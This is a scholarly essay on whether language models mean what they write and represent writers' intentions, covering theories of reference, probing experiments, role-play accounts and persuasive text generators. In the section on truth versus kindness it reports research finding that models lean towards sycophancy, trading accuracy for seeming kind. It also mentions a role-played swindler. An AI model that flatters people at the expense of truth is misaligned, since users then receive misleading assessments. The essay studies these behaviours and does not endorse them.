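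That criticism seems right. The positive argument depends more on how one reads "as" in Austin's definition. Green requires only that grammar influence the output, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that nobody utters words *as* English without some attitude towards English. Green's reading also applies to very simple programs. One that Lutz ran in 1959 combined words from Kafka's *The Castle* into sentences such as "Not every castle is old". It followed a grammatical pattern, so on Green's reading it presumably performed a phatic act. That result isn't absurd, since the sentence is in German and is true, though Bense would have objected.

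Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion by separating theories of how thoughts come to be about things from theories of how words do. Most of the debate is about whether models satisfy theories of the first kind, and Grindrod doubts that they do. But words depend on an existing language, and a user can rely on it without having the thoughts that first gave the words their meaning. Grindrod applies two theories of the second kind, Millikan's account of the functions of words and Gareth Evans's account of naming practices, and concludes that models use words meaningfully. On Evans's account, though, models can't act as producers of a naming practice, as people who know the bearer of a name can, and only use names that such people keep going.

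### What the designers wanted

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's chains but still holds that a model's sentences can be true or false. On its account, the relevant intentions are those of the people who built the model. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it shows the correct temperature it displays a truth, because someone designed it to do so. Similarly, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and get messages from their bank addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them, although no employee was thinking of either, because the bank set up a system for writing to its customers and the customers filled in its forms.

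On this view, ChatGPT's purpose is to give true and relevant answers, and its words get their meaning from that purpose. ChatGPT also depends on human writing. If lightning in a swamp happened to assemble an exact duplicate of the model, the duplicate would print the same answers, but they would be no truer than the poem on the beach.

The essay relies heavily on ChatGPT's replies about how it works, which are a weak basis for rejecting Koch because they mostly repeat published descriptions of language models. A more serious problem here is that the argument fits GPT-2 much less well than ChatGPT. People design thermostats and, to a large extent, chatbots to state truths, but nobody designed GPT-2 to do so.

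### One sentence from GPT-2

OpenAI once gave GPT-2 an opening in which thieves steal a train carriage full of nuclear material in Cincinnati. In the continuation, which Henrickson and Meroño Peñuela reprint, "Tom Hicks, the U.S. Energy Secretary" comments on the theft and says, "Our top priority is to secure the theft". Condensed into one sentence, GPT-2's report is:

> Tom Hicks, the U.S. Energy Secretary, said that the top priority was to secure the theft.

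The United States has never had an Energy Secretary called Tom Hicks. But a Texan businessman of that name once co-owned Liverpool Football Club, and another Tom Hicks was in charge of energy policy at the US Navy. GPT-2 may have learned the name from pages about one of them, or combined a common first name with a common surname. "Secure" is ambiguous too. It can mean "make safe", which is odd when applied to a theft, or "obtain", which would imply that the Secretary supports the thieves.

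| View | "Tom Hicks" | "secure" | The whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapp and Michaels | Only looks like a name, unless GPT-2 has intentions | Only looks like a word | Neither true nor false |
| Collins and Skover | Whoever the reader takes it to be | Whatever the reader takes it to mean | True or false only as a reader interprets it |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Refers to nobody | Means nothing, though readers will choose "make safe" | Neither true nor false |
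| Koch; Mandelkern and Linzen | One of the two men, if GPT-2 got the name from text about him; nobody, if it made the name up | An English word with both senses, and its history doesn't choose between them | False if the name refers to someone |
| Grindrod | A name GPT-2 can use but not introduce, so it needs an existing practice | An English word with its usual senses | False if there is such a practice behind the name |
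| Green | A name, ambiguous between its bearers | Ambiguous, though the context favours "make safe" | False on every reading |
| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | Whoever best fits the descriptions that go with the name | Whatever serves the designers' purpose | Doubtful, because nobody designed GPT-2 to state truths |

The ambiguities don't matter here, because the sentence is false whichever Tom Hicks and whichever sense of "secure" we choose. They would matter if GPT-2 had written "Tom Hicks once owned part of Liverpool Football Club", which is true of the businessman and false of the official. A person who wrote that would have had one of them in mind. With GPT-2, the surrounding text might determine who the name refers to. If it doesn't, Green accepts that there may be no fact about who it refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about a sentence like that, but wrong to draw the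 same conclusion about "A bat is not a fish".

If causal chains, an existing language or a phatic act is enough to give words their meaning, a sentence can be true or false even when its producer communicates nothing. The argument from design allows this for thermostats and probably for ChatGPT. The most convincing of these accounts is the one Grindrod shares with the defenders of causal chains, that GPT-2's words belong to English because they come from people who were using English. It explains why the waves and the ant are different from GPT-2, and it doesn't depend on what OpenAI wanted. On this account, a false English sentence would have misinformed anyone who believed the report from Cincinnati, even if GPT-2 communicated nothing.

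## Do language models represent the intentions of writers?

The people from whom GPT-2 got its English also wanted something when they wrote, such as a refund or a reader's agreement. Andreas argues that a network trained only on their text can learn about these aims too, and makes two claims:

1. While predicting the next word, a language model sometimes infers rough and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever probably wrote the text so far.
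2. These representations then affect what the model writes in the same way that a person's intentions affect what that person writes.

Andreas limits both claims to some contexts and does not think they make language models human-like in general.

### Why it helps to guess the author

Andreas starts from a standard picture of action, the belief-desire-intention model. People have beliefs B about the world and desires D about how they would like it to be. These lead to a communicative intention I, which leads to an utterance U. Nina believes that the milk is off and wants Omar's coffee to be drinkable, so she intends to warn him, and so she writes the note. For a whole collection of text, each step is a random draw:

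$$(B,D)\sim p_{\text{agent}},\qquad I\sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot\mid B,D),\qquad U\sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot\mid I)$$

A language model receives only the utterances, but the hidden steps affect what comes next. Write a for everything relevant about the author. The probability of the next token is then an average over possible authors, weighted by how likely each one is given the text so far:

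$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t)=\sum_a p(a\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t)\;p(x_{t+1}\mid a,x_1,\ldots,x_t)$$

A network doesn't have to carry out this sum, but the better it predicts, the closer its predictions must be to the result. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Facts about vegetables are little help in continuing it, and it is more useful to know what else someone who believes that would believe.

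### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions, such as "cats are mammals". A third of the authors believe the propositions in a set A, a third believe those in a different set B, and the rest, called O-type, believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, without labels for author type, and trained a small recurrent network on them. This kind of network processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a list of numbers called its hidden state.

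Suppose that the two sets are the same size and don't overlap. If an article's first five propositions all come from A, then either the author believes only A, or an O-type author happened to pick five in a row from A, which has a 1 in 32 chance. The A-type author is therefore 32 times as likely, and the sixth proposition has about a 98% chance of also coming from A. A model that didn't track the author would assign this a probability of 50%. The sixth proposition would then contribute about −0.69 to the training objective instead of −0.02, so training pushes the network towards inferring which type of author is writing.

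The trained network wrote like individual authors: 31% of its articles fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. Andreas then trained a simple classifier to predict the author's type from the network's hidden state at the fifth token, and it was right for 98% of new articles. If each token is one proposition, no classifier could do much better, because one O-type author in sixteen begins with five propositions from the same set and can't yet be told apart from an A-type or B-type author.

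For the second claim, Andreas averaged the hidden states from A-type articles and started the network from that average. The network then generated A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type propositions the rest of the time.

This is good evidence for both claims if authors only list things they believe. But these authors have no readers and want nothing from anyone, so the network inferred only their beliefs. Andreas acknowledges that real authors write to achieve goals and turns to networks trained on real text.

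### The sentiment neuron

Product reviews resemble the encyclopedia in that each has one author and the authors disagree. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on over 82 million Amazon reviews at OpenAI, two years before GPT-2. It learned to predict the reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time, without access to the star ratings. One of the 4,096 numbers in its hidden state tracked whether the text was favourable. Using only that number and a cut-off value, the team sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy. Using all 4,096 gave 92.88%.

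They also fixed the number while the network generated text. At +1 it produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints, including one about a blank package that was "A waste of time and money". Some of the negative samples still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that the neuron mattered less than it seemed. When they removed it and trained a classifier on the rest of the hidden state, accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. Classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen numbers usually did better than the neuron alone. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of short film reviews, accuracy with the full hidden state dropped from 91.76% to 52.17%. The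 hidden state apparently reflects the tone of the latest words more than any settled judgement by the reviewer.

Andreas treats the neuron as representing an intention to express an attitude, which goes further than the experiment supports. A reviewer who simply loves a hammock and one who wants other people to buy it will use many of the same words, and nothing in the experiment distinguishes them.

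Another of Andreas's examples bears more directly on writers' goals. Researchers asked language models questions to which the most common answer on the web is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the questions, so the models must have adjusted to the kind of author the prompts implied.

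### Praise or criticism

In *They Infer What You Meant*, published in July 2026, Alex Kwon looked inside the network for the intentions of people who write to a model. In each message, someone shares a thing they have made and wants it either recognised as an achievement or evaluated. The messages differ only in the clause before a shared ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One sender says they are proud of the birdhouse and don't usually share such things, while another asks the model to be blunt about its flaws.

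Kwon trained a probe, which is a small classifier that takes a network's hidden state as its input. In this case the input was the state h just before the model begins its reply. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{wants recognition}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training uses messages whose intent is known and adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, not the language model. Because h contains thousands of numbers and Kwon had only 120 messages, a probe could easily find a pattern unrelated to intent. The controls address this problem. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba.

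| Control | What it guards against | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train on seven pairs of phrasings and test on an eighth | A probe that has memorised particular wordings | 74% at layer 6, rising to 100% at layer 24 |
| Replace the hidden state with a count of the words in the message | Wording that gives the answer away | 48%, about the same as guessing |
| Shuffle the labels before training | A probe flexible enough to fit anything | At most 61% in the layers reported |
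| Have both kinds of sender make an explicit request | A probe that only detects whether there is a request | Up to 97%, against 69% from counting words |

Six models from four families all reached 100% on the main test. Probes also worked when senders didn't state what they wanted. If one sender says the object is a birthday present for their mother and another says it is going in a portfolio, people can guess which of them wants criticism. Probes got 87–95% of such cases right, while counting words got 65%.

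The most relevant result for GPT-2 and XLNet comes from Kwon's tests of two base models, which had not been post-trained. Probes were right 99% of the time on both, so predicting text was enough for these networks to learn the distinction. This makes it more plausible that GPT-2 learned something similar, but both base models are much newer than GPT-2, and even the smaller one has twice as many parameters.

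Representing the intent didn't guarantee a suitable reply. When the writer wanted recognition, three of the six models replied suitably only 57–65% of the time and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. The other three replied suitably 82–93% of the time. In Qwen2.5-3B, Kwon raised this rate from 65% to 98% by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state at layer 30. None of 48 random changes of the same size had as strong an effect.

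This is weaker support for Andreas's second claim than it appears. The same kind of change had almost no effect at layer 24, where the probe was perfect. In two of the models, this kind of change also suppressed most of the criticism that other senders had requested. Kwon then tried a different pair of intentions, wanting sympathy and wanting a solution. Probes could still distinguish them in all six models, but steering worked no better than random changes in the two models where Kwon tested it.

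### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe is like a doctor who can tell from Grice's measles spots that a child has measles. The spots don't represent the disease to the child, who may never notice them. Likewise, a hidden state can carry information about a sender's intent without the network using it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) therefore distinguishes classical probing, which looks for a correlation between the hidden state and some property, from causal probing, which changes the hidden state and checks what happens to the output.

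It is also hard to tell whether a model plans what it writes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that the hidden state may contain information about later events in a story because the network anticipates them, or only because the same information helps it predict the current word. The evidence for planning would be stronger if a change altered both a later word and the words leading up to it, just as a poet who decides to end a line with "night" instead of "day" usually has to rewrite the rest of the line.

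### Choosing between truth and kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, inferred goals from a model's choice of words instead of its hidden states. In one of their scenarios, someone who baked a cake asks the speaker how it tasted. The language model receives the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies: four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

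They analysed the choices with a model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech in people. It gives each reply u a value that depends on the true rating s and on how a listener L would interpret the reply:

$$U(u)=\omega_{\text{inf}}\log P_L(s\mid u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_L(s'\mid u)}[s']+\omega_{\text{pre}}\log P_L(\phi\mid u)$$

The first term increases with the probability that the listener works out the true rating. The second is the average rating the listener will infer, on the assumption that higher ratings are nicer to hear. The third concerns the impression the speaker wants to make, from purely kind (φ = 0) to purely informative (φ = 1). The three ω's are the weights on these goals. Speakers pick a reply with probability proportional to exp(αU), so a larger α makes them favour the best reply more strongly.

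In a made-up example that leaves out the third term, a speaker describes a one-star cake. "Terrible" gives the listener an 80% chance of inferring one star, with an average guess of 1.2, and "not amazing" gives a 30% chance and an average of 2.2. With weights of 0.7 on informing and 0.3 on kindness, "terrible" scores 0.20 and "not amazing" scores −0.18. If the weights are swapped, the scores are 0.77 and 1.18, so "not amazing" becomes the better choice. Murthy and colleagues started from the replies a language model had chosen and looked for the weights that best explained them.

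Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, since superseded. With no particular instructions, versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than versions that didn't, meaning they leaned further towards appearing informative. When the prompt told them to make someone feel good, all three companies' models put less weight on informing and more on how they came across, and φ fell sharply. The researchers consider this a sign of sycophancy, in which a speaker tries to look kind without giving much weight to the listener's feelings or to the truth. Goals like this changed the models' choices more than they changed people's.

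The network doesn't necessarily represent a listener just because the equation includes one. A network that had only learned that people call bad cakes "not amazing" could produce the same weights. In one version of the test, the models were asked what the speaker would be most likely to say, which is a prediction about a character. The large effect of a short prompt also suggests that the models were adopting whichever goals the prompt described, as they did with Professor Smith.

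### Writing a letter for someone else

Suppose a novelist writes a letter in which a tenant asks a landlord to mend a leaking roof. The novelist represents the tenant's intention, and that intention controls the letter, including its tone, but the novelist doesn't want any landlord to mend a roof. Both of Andreas's claims are true of the novelist, so they aren't enough to show that a writer has the intention that shapes the text.

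Andreas says the encyclopedia model as a whole is "clearly not" an agent with communicative intent, because it doesn't keep to one coherent set of beliefs from one article to the next. It can still write as an A-type author would.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply a similar idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A chatbot built on a base model starts from a hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue, and the model continues the script as such a character would. Shanahan and colleagues call the characters simulacra, and the network together with its sampling procedure the simulator. A character can have beliefs and goals in the story, but they hold that the simulator has none of its own, and that the whole thing is "role-play all the way down". A novelist, by contrast, has goals outside the story, such as entertaining people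 or earning a living.

They were writing about base models, and found it unclear how much of the account still applies after post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, think much of it does. They argue that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, but leave open whether there is any agency outside that character. Even if there is none, philosophers disagree about what that implies. *Fictionalism about Personas* contrasts realism, the view that the model really has the character's mental states, with the view that the character is a fiction the model generates.

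### Twenty questions and Hangman

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show that a model doesn't settle on a character in advance. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot answers each question consistently with its earlier answers and, when the player gives up, names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which shows that it had not settled on one beforehand.

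Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. After four turns of the game, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. The model passed only if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the rest. Four models passed in 2–12% of games when they had no private memory between turns, and in 76–100% when they had a private note that they rewrote every turn.

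Baldelli and colleagues also argue that a model cannot succeed without memory. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses M. The right answer is yes if the word is "game" and no if it is "cake", but the model receives the same transcript either way, so it has no basis for answering differently. This assumes the word could have been either, and a program that always chose "cake" could play consistently without memory.

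GPT-2's internal state at each word depends only on its parameters and the text so far. A person can write "The milk" already intending to add "is off". Given those two words, GPT-2 computes the same probabilities every time, and when it samples, a random draw determines whether it continues with "is off" or "is in the fridge door". It may represent likely continuations in advance, but it can't be committed to one of them unless the text already favours it.

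Commitment is different from purpose. Someone with severe amnesia might forget the word in Hangman and still want to win, and storing "cake" in a note doesn't make a program want anything.

### When the outcome is guaranteed

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would no longer want to if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still light the fire if the car was going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he was going to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

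Nina passes this test, since she wouldn't leave a note if Omar already knew about the milk. If you add to GPT-2's prompt that Omar already knows, it may well continue the story without a note, but that would only show that it can write Nina plausibly. The novelist would also leave out the tenant's letter if the landlord in the story had already mended the roof. To find out what the novelist wants, you would have to change something outside the story, for example by cancelling the book contract.

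GPT-2 receives only text to continue, and it gets no feedback on whether a reader believed or did anything. A fact about its actual readers can affect its writing only if somebody puts that fact into the text. This is a better reason to deny that GPT-2 aims to affect its readers than any failure to understand people, because it would apply even if GPT-2 represented every author perfectly.

It applies less well to a system that can send email and read the replies. Such a system might play an assistant who wants a colleague to move a meeting, and stop writing once the colleague agrees. Here the story is about the real world, so whatever guarantees the outcome in the story also guarantees it in reality, and Ward and colleagues' test no longer separates playing the part from having the aim. Checking whether the aim survives a change of role would not settle the question, because barristers do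 try to persuade judges even though their aims change with the client. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction starts to look "a little moot" once role play has real effects. They note that someone who has sent money to a swindler's account would get little comfort from learning that the swindler was only a character.

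## How can a program choose words for their effect on a reader?

Forty years before GPT-2, researchers described a program that starts with a change it is supposed to bring about in a particular person and works backwards to find something to say.

### Speech acts as steps in a plan

Planning programs of the 1970s solved problems by chaining actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. For example, walking from the kitchen to the hall has the precondition that you are in the kitchen and the effect that you are in the hall. Given a goal, the program finds an action that achieves it, then looks for other actions that establish the first action's preconditions, and continues until all the remaining preconditions are already true.

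Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, added informing and requesting to the list of actions. The effects of these acts are changes in what the hearer believes. Suppose the goal is that Omar believes the milk is off. The plan, read backwards from the goal, is then:

1. Convincing Omar would achieve the goal. Its precondition is that Omar believes that Nina believes the milk is off.
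2. Informing Omar would establish that precondition. Its own precondition is that Nina believes the milk is off.
3. Nina does believe this, so the plan is complete.

Informing and convincing are separate steps because, as Austin pointed out, speakers don't control whether anyone believes them. Cohen and Perrault concede that their version of convincing is crude, since the hearer accepts whatever he thinks the speaker believes. Oddly, it also lets a liar come to believe his own lie, because once the hearer believes it, the liar can adopt it on the hearer's authority.

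The program plans requests in a similar way. To get John out of a room, it plans to ask him to leave. John will then know that the speaker wants him to go, and in this simplified model that is enough to make him want to go. Telling him "I want you to leave" would work equally well. But if the program already has a record that John wants to leave, it plans no request, because a rule stops it from including any action whose effect will hold anyway. This rule, which has no counterpart in GPT-2, is very close to Ward and colleagues' test for intention, in which an agent loses its reason to act once the outcome is guaranteed.

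Cohen had written a program that could construct most of these plans. But the program output a list of acts, and Cohen and Perrault left open how to put them into English.

### The same events for different readers

PAULINE, a program Eduard Hovy wrote at Yale in the 1980s, produced English text. It took a description of events, along with settings for what the reader knew and what the speaker wanted to achieve, and chose both content and wording to suit those settings.

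Hovy (1987) illustrates this with an imaginary primary election between Jimmy Carter and Edward Kennedy. Kennedy wins by 335 votes, but Carter keeps the overall lead. A political expert needs only the two vote totals and can work out what they mean. A reader with little interest in the contest is better off with the conclusion that Kennedy narrowed Carter's lead. If the speaker is for Carter, a keen Kennedy supporter will understand the figures but is likely to draw the wrong conclusion from them, so PAULINE gives both the figures and the interpretation.

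The conclusion was not in PAULINE's input. The program had to infer it from the facts that both results came from the same primary and that Carter was ahead both before and after it. PAULINE could also look for interpretations that favoured one side. For example, when two parties wanted incompatible things and the party the speaker opposed tried to force the outcome, PAULINE described the action as a confrontation.

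Hovy used such rules on a real dispute. In April 1986, students at Yale built a shantytown on a university plaza to press the university to sell its investments in companies doing business in South Africa. In PAULINE's neutral account, a number of students built the shantytown, officials destroyed it, and the police made arrests. The version slanted against the protesters omits the arrests. It says that a "small number" of students "took over" the plaza to force the university to sell, that officials "had to disassemble" the shantytown, and that Yale was being conciliatory when it later let the students rebuild it. PAULINE could produce over 100 versions of this episode.

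The slanted version would probably make a reader think less of the students, and PAULINE chose its wording for that purpose. It did so by following rules about which kinds of wording serve which purposes. It could not predict how a given reader would react to a given sentence, and Hovy's paper gives examples but no tests on readers.

### Letters to smokers

A medical trial in Aberdeen tested whether a program's text had the intended effect. A system called STOP used each smoker's answers to a four-page questionnaire to write a letter encouraging them to give up smoking. Experts on smoking and on patient information worked out the phrases and rules with the programmers, according to *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001). The rules first sorted smokers into seven categories by whether they intended to stop and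 how they weighed the pros and cons of smoking. Other answers then determined the details of each letter.

In *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, Reiter, Robertson and colleagues (2001) print a letter to a woman they call Heather Stewart. She had smoked for 20 years and didn't intend to stop in the next six months. The letter uses a pair of scales, tipped towards stopping, to list what she likes and dislikes about smoking. It reminds her that she once stopped for more than a month, and answers her worries about stress and putting on weight.

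The researchers wrote to 7,427 patients at six medical practices, and 2,553 smokers took part. They randomly assigned the smokers to three groups. One group received tailored letters. Another received a standard letter, essentially what STOP produced from a blank questionnaire. The third received only a note thanking them for taking part. Six months later, 154 people said they had stopped smoking, and saliva tests confirmed 89 of them. The researchers counted everyone else as smokers.

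| Letter | Smokers | Confirmed to have stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 857 | 30 | 3.5% |
| Standard | 846 | 37 | 4.4% |
| Thank-you note only | 850 | 22 | 2.6% |

The tailored group happened to include the most heavy smokers and the standard group the fewest. Even after adjusting for this, the tailored letters did no better than the standard ones, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers later published an account of the project titled *Lessons from a failure*.

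The tailored letters did have some effects. In the follow-up reported by Lennox and colleagues, 64% of the people who were sent one remembered it, compared with 46% for the standard letter, and more people had kept it. About a fifth of those sent neither letter also said they remembered getting one. Among heavy smokers who didn't stop, those sent a tailored letter were more likely than those sent no letter to have moved closer to trying. But one recipient objected, "Smoking obviously impairs my physical health — not my intelligence!" People also found the tailored letters no more useful or relevant than the standard one.

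Reiter and colleagues could not tell why the tailoring had failed. Perhaps a letter from the doctor has the same effect whatever its wording, or a questionnaire reveals too little about a person's life, or the trial was too small to detect a benefit. The most interesting possibility is that the rules were based on wrong assumptions about readers. STOP followed a standard theory of how people give up smoking and included practical tips in only about a third of its tailored letters, for people it classified as ready for them. The standard letter always included the tips, and the most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters was a lack of practical advice. If the tips would have helped the other smokers too, tailoring made their letters worse.

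Tailoring may still work, despite STOP's failure. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* cites a review of 25 trials with over 28,000 smokers, in which people given tailored materials were about 31% more likely to stop smoking. The evidence was strongest where the comparison group received nothing.

The people who built STOP plainly wanted smokers to quit, even though it failed. That aim is harder to find in the program itself. STOP matched smokers' answers to paragraphs without estimating how likely a letter was to work, and it would have kept sending the same letters however many people ignored them.

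### A goal as a change in the world

Both PAULINE and STOP relied on experts to decide in advance what would work on whom. To make that decision itself, a program needs a description of the intended effect and a way to predict which words will produce it.

Giulianelli (2022), in *Towards Pragmatic Production Strategies for Natural Language Generation Tasks*, gives a general definition of such a result. Let W be the set of possible states of the world, which include what the audience believes, feels and pays attention to. A speaker's communicative goal is a function G that takes the present state w to the state w\* that the speaker wants:

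$$G: W\to W,\qquad w\mapsto w^*$$

When Nina writes her note, w is a world in which the milk is off and Omar doesn't know. In w\*, the milk is still off, and Omar believes it is. If she wanted to make him laugh, w\* would be a world in which Omar is amused, and she might do better to write something obviously false.

It also takes effort for the speaker to work out what to say and say it, and for the audience to process it and relate it to the situation. On Giulianelli's account, speakers weigh all this effort against the benefit of getting closer to w\*. A language model like GPT-3 merges everything into one number, the probability of the next word. Decoding methods such as beam search then treat more probable text as better, regardless of what anyone is trying to achieve with it.

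Giulianelli's definition blurs the distinction between understanding a speaker's goal and fulfilling it. Giulianelli writes D for the change that the audience works out from the words, and says that communication succeeds when D(w) is approximately G(w). For statements, though, D is also the change in what the audience believes. Omar might understand that Nina wants him to think the milk is off, but not believe it because he suspects she wants the milk for herself. Cohen and Perrault kept understanding and belief apart by separating informing from convincing.

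### A blue square, a blue circle and a green square

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, formalizes the prediction of a listener's response. The equation for polite speech that Murthy and colleagues used to study language models belongs to the same family. The online textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* works out the basic version by hand for three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants the listener to pick out one of them and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

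The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who assumes that the word is true of the object and thinks no further. Let T(u, s) be 1 if the word u is true of the object s and 0 if it isn't, and let P(s) be how likely the listener thought each object was beforehand. Then

$$L_0(s\mid u)=\frac{T(u,s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'}T(u,s')\,P(s')}$$

If all three objects are equally likely at the start, the literal listener assigns a probability of 1/2 to the blue square and 1/2 to the blue circle after hearing "blue". After hearing "square", it assigns 1/2 to each of the two squares. "Circle" and "green" each fit only one object.

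The speaker prefers words that make this listener confident of the right object, and dislikes costly ones. The value of a word is therefore

$$U(u;s)=\log L_0(s\mid u)-C(u)$$

where C(u) is the cost of saying it. As in the equation for polite speech, the speaker picks each word with a probability that rises with its value, and a larger α favours the best word more strongly:

$$S(u\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\alpha\,U(u;s))}{\sum_{u'}\exp(\alpha\,U(u';s))}$$

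With no costs and α = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to L₀. For the blue circle, "blue" gets a weight of 1/2 and "circle" a weight of 1. Dividing both by their total of 3/2 gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two times in three. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

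| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A more sophisticated listener, called the pragmatic listener, asks why the speaker chose this word. Bayes' rule gives

$$L_1(s\mid u)=\frac{S(u\mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'}S(u\mid s')\,P(s')}$$

When the speaker says "blue", the listener uses the first column of the table. The blue square gets a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and the blue circle gets 0.4. "Blue" is equally true of both, but a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

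The result depends on what the listener assumes about the speaker. With α = 2, the speaker is more careful and says "circle" for the blue circle four times in five, so the pragmatic listener's probability for the blue square rises to about 0.71. The inference weakens if "circle" is hard to say. With α = 1 and a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69) for that word alone, a speaker who means the blue circle is equally likely to say "circle" or "blue". A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" then considers the two blue objects equally likely.

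People do reason roughly like this. In experiments on such scenes, participants divided $100 between the possible answers according to how likely they thought each was. Goodman (2018), in *How language works*, reports that the model's predictions matched the average bets almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), with 206 people judging what a speaker would say and 263 judging what a speaker meant. However, these are averages, and the participants had very few words to choose between. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, note that speakers who are free to choose often say more than the model requires, such as "glasses and no hat" where "glasses" would do. That may be sensible when the speaker isn't sure the listener will draw the inference. The model may describe what listeners expect from speakers better than it describes what speakers do.

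### Adding a listener to a neural network

Real pictures and sentences can't be listed in a table, so researchers replace the literal listener with a network that has learned to predict what listeners do. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) describes such a system. Its speaker is a network that describes one of six photographs so that a listener can pick it out. The speaker learned from descriptions that people had written of scenes from five areas: food, appliances, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and vehicles. Each listener is another network that learned from only one of these areas. Given a description of a salad, a listener trained on indoor scenes picks the right photograph only slightly more often than chance.

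The speaker also has a simulator, a third network trained to predict which photograph a particular type of listener will choose. The system then works in a loop:

1. The speaker produces a description from its starting state h, a list of numbers that summarises the photographs and the target.
2. The simulator predicts which photograph the listener will choose.
3. If the prediction is the target, the system sends the description.
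4. If it isn't, the system adjusts h so as to make the right choice more probable, and the speaker tries again from the new state, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The adjustment in the last step uses the same mathematics as training, but it changes only h and leaves the speaker's parameters alone. With v for the photographs, t for the target and η for the size of the step, it is roughly

$$h\leftarrow h+\eta\,\nabla_h \log P_{\text{sim}}(t\mid v,u,h)$$

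The table shows how often the listeners chose the right photograph. Guessing would give 16.7%.

| Simulator | Area the listener knows | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 19.1% |
| Predicts a listener who knows every area | 65.1% | 19.1% |
| Predicts this type of listener | 71.8% | 26.7% |

The middle row is the most informative because it shows that checking descriptions against a general listener helped with familiar subjects but not with unfamiliar ones. The speaker improved on unfamiliar subjects only when it had a prediction about the particular audience, and even then it failed nearly three times in four.

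Some of the changes are ones a thoughtful person might make. For a listener who knew only about food, the speaker stopped mentioning a truck and described an outdoor scene as "pink donuts". Other changes are stranger. For a listener who knew only indoor scenes, the speaker described a picture of a salad as "must bookshelves in the salad?" The simulator predicted that this would work, and *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* acknowledges that such descriptions may make sense to artificial listeners but not to people.

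A large language model can also simulate the audience. Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a situation and a goal, and had it write advice, turn the advice into possible messages, and compare the messages from the recipients' point of view. In one scenario, a teenager has to comment on his date's jacket, which he doesn't think suits her. In one candidate reply, he tells her that it brings out the sparkle in her eyes. GPT-4 then judged which of two replies she would prefer. The system chose the message that won the most comparisons.

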